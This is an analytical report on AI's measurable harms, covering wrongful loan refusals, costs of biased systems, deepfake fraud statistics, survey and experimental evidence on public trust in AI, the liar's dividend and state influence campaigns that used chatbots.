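Suppose 100,000 people apply to a lender, a faulty model raises the share of wrongful refusals by 2 percentage points, and each one costs the applicant $500. The total is

100,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $1 million.

The $500 could be the extra interest on a one-year, $10,000 loan from another lender that charges 5 percentage points more. All three numbers in the formula are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds their errors.

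| Assumption changed | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1 million |
| 50,000 applicants | $500,000 |
| Rise of 0.5 points | $250,000 |
| Rise of 4 points | $2 million |
| $50 each, because most people soon find a similar loan | $100,000 |
| $5,000 each, because many lose a home or a business | $10 million |
| Rise of 0.5 points and $50 each | $25,000 |
| Rise of 4 points and $5,000 each | $20 million |

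The last two estimates differ by a factor of 800, although none of the assumptions behind them is absurd. The cost per person matters most here, and it is also the number lenders are least likely to know, because they don't track what happens to the people they refuse.

The 2-point rise in wrongful refusals is also hard to measure. If an auditor checks 1,000 reliable applicants under each system and finds that the old one refused 10 per cent and the new one 12 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. At $500 per wrongful refusal, that interval runs from a saving of about $370,000 to a loss of $2.4 million. The auditor also has to know which applicants were reliable, which is hard to establish for those who were refused because they never had a loan to repay.

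A loss to applicants is not always a loss to the economy. If a landlord wrongly refuses one tenant, another tenant gets the apartment. The refusal is still unfair, but counting only the refused tenants' losses would overstate the total economic damage.

### Costs to organisations

Organisations publish little about what correcting a biased system costs them. The manufacturer of the hospital program that used cost as a proxy for illness removed most of the bias by changing what the program predicted, but there is no public figure for what that work cost. In 2022, Meta settled a US government case over how its algorithms chose who saw housing advertisements. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and had to build a new system for distributing the advertisements. Building that system probably cost far more than the penalty.

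In a statement quoted in *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit* (2024), SafeRent said it settled because defending its score in court would divert time and resources from its main business. Amsterdam spent about €535,000, including consultants, on a welfare model it later abandoned. Apart from compensation in the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals, where automation was only part of the problem, the documented costs of biased systems are mostly in the hundreds of thousands or low millions. That may partly reflect which costs become public, since a company that quietly withdraws a model has no reason to announce what it spent.

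Inaccurate models can cost their owners a lot of money even if they do not discriminate. The property company Zillow relied on its own price forecasts to buy houses for resale. In the third quarter of 2021 it wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, and it then closed the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Managers also contributed to the loss. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had raised offers above the algorithm's estimates to win more deals.

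### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Voice-cloning software turns a short recording of someone into numbers that describe the voice, then generates speech in that voice from any text. Face-swapping software tracks a criminal's expressions and redraws each video frame with another person's face. Criminals can also make clips in advance from public videos. They then contact the victim, give an urgent or secret reason to pay, and ask for a transfer that is hard to reverse. The victim can often stop the fraud by hanging up and calling the impersonated person on a known number.

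The best-known case involves Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues. All of them were fakes, which police believed the criminals had prepared from existing footage. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. AI was probably decisive, because the written message alone had not convinced the employee.

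Most reported cases involve other methods. PPC Land describes fake celebrity endorsements for investment clubs, invented romantic partners whose messages come from a chatbot, and calls in the cloned voice of a relative who supposedly needs money in an emergency. Some job applicants use false voices and faces in interviews, often to get access to a company's network.

### How much of the loss involves AI

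The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the newest official American figures. People reported $20.877 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. For the first time, the report also has an "AI Related" label, which covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or 4.3 per cent of all reported losses. The figures for AI by type of crime are from PPC Land's account of the report.

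| Type of crime | Total loss | Labelled as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | almost $13 million | 3.6% |

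In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, as they did at Arup. One more theft of that size would have nearly doubled the AI-related figure for this crime, so that figure could vary widely from year to year by chance.

According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told The Register that it assigns the label based on victims' statements and keywords. The label therefore misses people who never realised that a voice was fake, and probably many who got a false support number from a chatbot. It could also include people who mentioned AI only because a fraudster had promised them profits from a nonexistent "AI trading" program. The FBI argues that the small AI share of investment losses shows that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the share would also be small if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

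Some news reports attribute losses to AI that the FBI did not label as AI-related. *FBI Cyber Crime Center Reports AI Deepfakes And Bots Stole $21 Billion* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) attributes the entire $21 billion to AI, more than 23 times the sum that the FBI labelled as AI-related.

### Losses that nobody reports

Only a small minority of victims report scams to the police or federal authorities, according to ConsumerAffairs' *American consumers are being bombarded with scams*. Surveys therefore produce larger totals than official reports. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults, about 6 per cent of whom had been victims that year. The estimate covers all scams, whether or not they involved AI.

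Gallup's total is sensitive to a few large losses. People lost $500 or less in 56 per cent of the scams, but the average loss was $5,578. Each respondent represents roughly 49,000 American adults, so if all answers had equal weight, one more respondent with a $50,000 loss would add about $2.5 billion to the national estimate.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that online crime losses total $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from fraud that uses AI. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to all losses. This is likely to overstate the total if people report large thefts more often than small ones. Suppose one victim loses $50,000 and reports it, while nine others lose $500 each and do not. Together they lost $54,500,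 but multiplying the reported loss by ten, because only one in ten victims reported, gives $500,000. Any errors in how the FBI labels fraud as AI-related also carry over into the $6.3 billion estimate.

### What AI added

Even a complete count of frauds that used AI would not measure the losses AI caused, because criminals faked company emails and impersonated relatives long before they could clone voices. If AI makes a type of fraud k times as lucrative, it causes a share of 1 − 1/k of the losses. If k is 1.2, AI caused about $149 million of the $893 million in losses, and criminals would have stolen the rest without AI. If k is 3, AI caused about $596 million.

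Frauds that the FBI did not label as involving AI could account for more of the damage. They caused about $20 billion in losses, and criminals can use chatbots to write messages, translate them and answer more victims at once without the victims noticing. If this help raised those losses by only 5 per cent, AI would be responsible for another $950 million, more than the $893 million the FBI labelled. The labelled figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the damage AI did. A more precise estimate would require comparing how often similar frauds succeed with and without AI, and criminals hold most of those records.

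## Whether trust has fallen, and why

Fraud with cloned voices can also affect people who never lose money, if it makes them doubt genuine calls from their bank or family. The 2018 Swedish warning listed loss of trust as one possible effect of faulty data and misuse. Loss of trust is harder to measure than financial loss, and it is not always harmful.

### What trust means

Trust is a willingness to rely on something that one cannot check. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a large survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They define trusting an AI system as accepting some risk, for instance by acting on its advice or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well.

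People can trust AI systems, the institutions that use them, or information in general, and people who trust one do not always trust the others. For example, a patient may trust a hospital's scan-reading program but distrust the welfare office's fraud model, or trust both and still doubt every video on social media.

How much trust a system deserves depends on how often it is right and what its mistakes cost. Suppose a chatbot's answer saves a worker 10 minutes if it is right and costs her 40 minutes if it is wrong. If the chance that it is right is p, relying on it pays when

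10p > 40(1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 0.8. A worker who thinks the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time will rely on it. If the true figure is 75 per cent, she loses an average of 2.5 minutes per answer, and learning the truth will lower her trust and save her time. Distrust does harm when it goes too far, for instance when a family does not claim a benefit it is entitled to. Surveys can rarely tell these cases apart, because they ask how much people trust AI but don't measure how reliable the systems are that people have in mind.

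### What the surveys measured

The Melbourne and KPMG study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Researchers collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The study found that 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither, so the announcement is not quite right that more than half are unwilling.

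The study's best evidence of a change comes from 17 countries that also took part in 2022.

| Share of people who | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Feel at least moderately worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 50% | 41% |

Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, with the largest fall in Japan, from 43 to 21 per cent. These questions come closer to the definition of trust than most others, and the fall is too large and too widespread to be chance. However, ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and many people who thought of film recommendations or navigation apps when first asked probably thought of chatbots two years later. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a change in what people take "AI" to mean.

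American survey data run to autumn 2026, but most of the surveys measure something other than trust. The Pew Research Center, for example, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
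| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Later changes have been about the size of the sampling error, which was 1.8 percentage points in 2026. Americans' concern has stayed high, but there is no clear evidence that it is growing every year. As Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, the 2021 question also included a short definition of AI and the phrase "computer programs". This wording may account for a little of the long-term change.

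Roser compares five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples, to see how much the wording matters. In Pew's survey, which offers a middle option, 9 per cent of people gave a positive answer and 37 per cent chose the middle. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 per cent chose good and 55 per cent chose harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the wording changes the apparent size of the gap a good deal but not its direction.

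The surveys disagree more about the trend. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes in its yearly survey with Bentley University improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Semafor reports that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to nearly 40 per cent in a year, and that only 27 per cent trust businesses to use AI responsibly. That last question measures trust in companies rather than in their software. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research, also found mixed evidence on how sentiment was changing and warned against generalising from Britain and the United States.

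In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought it too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. This is weak evidence about trust in AI's answers, since a person may want slower development because the systems work so well. The poll is better evidence about trust in institutions. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said they could trust neither, more than chose either the Democrats or the Republicans.

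Opinion elsewhere is less gloomy. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, but worry was high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Gillespie and colleagues found a similar divide, with 57 per cent of people in emerging economies willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. Because people answered online, the samples from poorer countries probably contain too many educated city dwellers, who tend to like AI more, but the gap is probably too wide for sampling alone to explain.

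### Why use can rise while trust falls

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent, and the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found growing use, alongside low trust and worsening opinions of AI.

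People can use a tool without trusting it, which resolves the apparent contradiction. The worker in the earlier example loses time when she relies blindly on a chatbot that is right 75 per cent of the time. If she can check an answer in 3 minutes and catch every mistake, she gains 7.5 minutes on average before checking, so the chatbot saves her 4.5 minutes per answer even though she doesn't trust it. Workers can often check a drafted email or piece of code in this way. A rejected loan applicant can't check the decision, so opinions formed at work may be a poor guide to trust in automated decisions.

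People can also find a product useful and still expect it to damage society. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

Within a country, people who use AI more tend to trust it more. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use. National trust can still fall as use grows, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 people use AI in one year, and 16 of those users and 36 of the 80 non-users trust it. Two years later, 60 people use AI, and 33 of those users and 10 of the 40 non-users trust it. A larger share of users than non-users trust AI in both years, but the total number of people who trust it falls from 52 to 43.

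Frequent use does not necessarily make people like AI. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 23 per cent of heavy users in the United States had a positive view of AI and 34 per cent a negative one. Among light users the figures were 15 and 47 per cent, close to the 11 and 46 per cent among non-users.

People's use of AI may not match the trust they report in surveys. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Relying on an unchecked answer counts as trust under the definition used here, whatever the person says about AI in general. Pressure may partly explain this reliance, since half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI. For these employees, trusting AI too much is probably a greater danger than trusting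 it too little.

### Whether people blame bias

A fall in trust after 2022 does not show that skewed data or misuse caused it, because people also worry about jobs, privacy and losing control of AI. Roser cites a September 2026 poll in which 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a fear that has little to do with skewed hiring tests.

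The timing is some evidence against bias as the main cause. Pew's measure of concern jumped after ChatGPT made AI familiar and started a public debate about its future, years after the best-known American cases, such as COMPAS and the hospital program, had come to light. A delayed effect is still possible, because chatbots may have given people a reason to care about older scandals.

When Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 possible harms, 68 per cent of people were worried about bias and unfair treatment, the lowest share for any of the harms, and 85 per cent were worried about cybersecurity. About 31 per cent said they had experienced or observed bias from AI, compared with 54 per cent for inaccurate results. These answers depend on what people can see, and a wrong answer from a chatbot is much easier to notice than bias in a hiring tool.

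The researchers also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. Confidence in institutions and existing laws had by far the strongest link (a coefficient of 0.62), followed by expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and concern about risks (−0.08). The study concludes that better safeguards would raise trust. That may be true, but the model can't establish it, because people answered all the questions at the same time and liking AI could equally make them think the laws are adequate. The questions also overlap, since being confident that companies will use AI in the public interest is nearly the same as trusting AI.

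### Experiments with a biased algorithm

Experiments can show which way causation runs, at least for a single step. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced this to the first stage of selection, where women received lower ratings. The story was the same for all participants except that the ratings came from either an algorithm or a human resources specialist.

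Outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 on a scale from 0 to 100 when an algorithm was responsible and 73 when a person was. The difference was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the team increased the sample to about 800. Adding people until a result appears can produce false findings, but the team registered the extension in advance, corrected for it, and found the same effect in five further experiments covering race, age and sex.

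Participants were less angry at an algorithm than at a person because they thought the algorithm had less of a prejudiced motive. Once the researchers accounted for this belief, the difference disappeared. Participants were angrier at an algorithm when they heard that its programmers were men at a company known for sexism. Among Norwegian technology workers, outrage averaged 6.2 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.6 for a person, but the gap did not appear among those who knew relatively little about AI.

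Outrage at the company followed a more complicated pattern. The researchers measured it before and after participants learned about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before participants learned of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Increase | 40.9 | 48.7 |

The increase was smaller for the algorithm, but people had disliked an algorithm screening applicants from the start. They ended up viewing the two companies about equally badly, with no significant difference between them. In another of the experiments, participants were less willing to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated. If jurors react the same way, that would matter for cases like *Mobley v. Workday*.

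A later set of experiments contradicts part of this. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report four studies with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain the difference. It is therefore uncertain how strongly people react to discrimination by an algorithm compared with a person. The earlier experiments by Bigman and colleagues do show clearly that news of discrimination makes people much angrier at a company, whether a person or an algorithm did the rating. But people who are angry at a company may not distrust it, and may still apply for its jobs.

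### Reliance after an error

Experiments on how people react to errors measure trust more directly, because participants have to decide whether to rely on a system. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well students would do on a business course. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and the true results were less likely to bet on the model than those who had seen no forecasts or results, even when they had watched it outperform the human. People were more forgiving of a human forecaster's errors.

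Some of that lost trust was a mistake, since participants gave up money by choosing the worse forecaster. In a 2018 follow-up, the same team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A bank that lets customers correct its data might gain trust in a similar way, although the experiment did not involve loans.

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants mostly did not see the advice fail, which may explain the difference. Similarly, participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment tended to follow a racially biased AI. People seem to start out fairly trusting and lose trust when they see a mistake, so hidden faults do little to reduce trust. Vancompernolle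 Vromman and colleagues call the evidence on algorithmic decisions fragmented, because researchers often study performance or fairness alone, though real applicants have to judge both.

### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Trust can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Students' trust in a professor dropped by 16 per cent when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. People who often used AI themselves reacted in much the same way.

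A follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attributes the effect to a sense that using AI departs from how people are supposed to do such work. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found an "AI penalty" for messages that AI had written or helped to write. These experiments measure trust in people who use AI, and none involved skewed data, false statements or attacks. Whether the penalty is deserved depends on whether the work is worse, and participants generally could not tell.

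The effect gives people a reason to hide their AI use. Trust fell even further when participants learned about the AI use from somebody else, but that encourages disclosure only if discovery is likely. For example, if disclosure would lower a client's trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 30, keeping quiet loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. More than half of the employees in the Melbourne and KPMG study said they avoided revealing their AI use and presented AI output as their own.

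Transparency, the usual remedy for opacity, can therefore reduce trust in the short run. That is a poor reason for secrecy, because customers who trust a designer only because they lack information have not made an informed choice. The level of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust, but Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, note that little is known about how much detail readers of AI-assisted news should get. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the loss of trust from disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common (University of Arizona).

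### Trust in government after the Dutch scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal should be a good test of whether a faulty system lowers trust in the state that uses it, because the harm was severe and the whole country heard about it. It would be rational for the families who lost money and homes to trust the state less, but it is much harder to say whether everyone else's trust fell too.

Trust in the Dutch government rose sharply when the pandemic began in 2020 and fell during 2021, after the government had resigned over the scandal. But lockdowns also continued that year, and coalition talks took a record 299 days, so comparing trust before and after the resignation cannot separate the scandal's effect from theirs. The election in March 2021, two months after the resignation, does not suggest a general revolt by voters either. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again and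 gained a seat.

A better test would follow parents who received childcare benefit and similar parents who did not, and compare how their trust changed as the facts came out. Studies that separate the effect of the scandal from that of the pandemic in this way are hard to find. Even a good study would not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because people may have lost trust in the tax authority without hearing that it used a risk model.

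### The liar's dividend

Fake recordings can help people who have done something wrong. If people know that software can fake a video, a politician caught on a real one can call it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

The logic works even on careful viewers. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a politician takes bribes. If he does, there is a 50 per cent chance that a recording of it will surface. If he doesn't, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will publish a fake one. After a recording appears, the chance that he is guilty is

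(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.96.

If fakes become so common that an innocent politician has a 20 per cent chance of facing one, the same calculation gives 0.52. The voter is right to be less sure, because the recording is weaker evidence. A guilty politician therefore benefits even though nobody has faked anything about him.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested such denials in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, each followed by an invented response from the politician involved. In some versions he falsely called the story misinformation and stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In others he blamed his opponents and appealed to his supporters. Both denials raised support for him, both within and outside his own party, and they worked better than an apology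 or silence.

The denials worked when participants had read about the scandal in text, but had little or no effect when they had seen it on video. Participants apparently still trusted video, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap to make. If viewers now expect fakes, denials may have become more effective against video. The false denials did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, so a politician can benefit from them without any wider loss of trust.

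The tactic has had less success in court. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a case about a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driving software might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath. Courts can examine where a recording came from, which voters usually don't do when they see one on their phones.

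### Deepfakes and trust in news

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The versions without an explanation left more people unsure whether the video was real than convinced that it was. Those who felt unsure reported less trust in news on social media. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so the evidence that uncertainty reduced trust is weaker than the evidence that the videos caused uncertainty. People who already distrust online news may also be quicker to doubt a video.

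Warnings about deepfakes can have a similar effect on their own. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real videos and no better at spotting fakes. News reports and awareness campaigns may therefore spread distrust to many people who never see a deepfake.

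Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 per cent of people agreed they find it hard to trust online information because they do not know whether it is real or AI-generated. The statement combines distrust with a reason for it, so someone who distrusts online information because of partisan websites might well agree. The survey also has no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot show whether trust has fallen. Only 47 per cent were confident that they could identify AI-generated misinformation, so some caution about online information seems justified.

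Trust in news has been steadier. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), a survey of 48 countries and territories, found that 40 per cent of people trust most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. Over that period, image generators and chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of people. The average could hide falls in some countries, and trust might have risen without AI, but the figures do not support the idea that AI-generated content has already destroyed trust in news. They are also compatible with people trusting established outlets more and everything else online less, which would be a sensible response to large numbers of fakes.

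### Influence campaigns run with AI

Governments and political groups ran covert influence campaigns long before they had language models. AI makes their material cheaper to write, but they still have to get people to read and believe it.

AI can write propaganda that is good enough to persuade readers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave American readers either real covert propaganda from Russia and Iran or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Agreement with the articles' main claims was 24 per cent among people who had read no article, 47 per cent after the real propaganda and 44 per cent after GPT-3's versions. Participants had to read the articles and answered immediately afterwards, whereas a real campaign has to compete for attention and its effect may fade within days.

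On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts of two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators had set up a sham research centre in Latin America, apparently without telling its local employees who they worked for. They used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, including reprints, in about a dozen outlets.

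The Iranian campaign's AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. In both campaigns, the more successful parts also relied on older methods such as front organisations and invented reporters. This suggests that distribution still limits these campaigns more than writing does. Similarly, the Pravda network's pages reached chatbot users mainly where better sources were missing.

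OpenAI can see what an account asks ChatGPT to write, but it usually cannot see how many people read the result or changed their minds. It also has an interest in showing that it catches abusers, and its count leaves out operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers. The announcement is good evidence that states use AI for propaganda, but it offers only weak evidence of how much they achieve and does not measure trust. Exposing a campaign could even lower trust more than the campaign itself, if people who read about forged leaks become more suspicious of real ones.

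### From experiments to national opinion

The experiments establish several individual links: people who learn of discrimination become angry at the company, people who see an algorithm err rely on it less, and falsely calling a written report fake can protect a politician. This evidence comes from laboratory studies, mostly of invented situations, with reactions measured within minutes. The claim that such episodes caused the fall in trust between 2022 and 2024 is inferred from surveys, and the inference is fairly weak because people worry about many other things. There is even less evidence that influence campaigns reduced trust, because neither OpenAI's account nor the trust surveys connect a particular campaign with a change in trust.

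One reason for the gap may be that few people hear about any one error. Suppose a scandal lowers trust by 20 percentage points among those who follow it, but only 5 per cent of the population do. The national figure then falls by 1 point, which a poll like AP-NORC's, with a sampling error of 2.9 points, would almost certainly miss. National surveys could therefore show no effect from a scandal even if everyone it harmed had lost trust. To detect that loss, researchers would have to survey the people harmed, ideally both before and after they learned what had happened.
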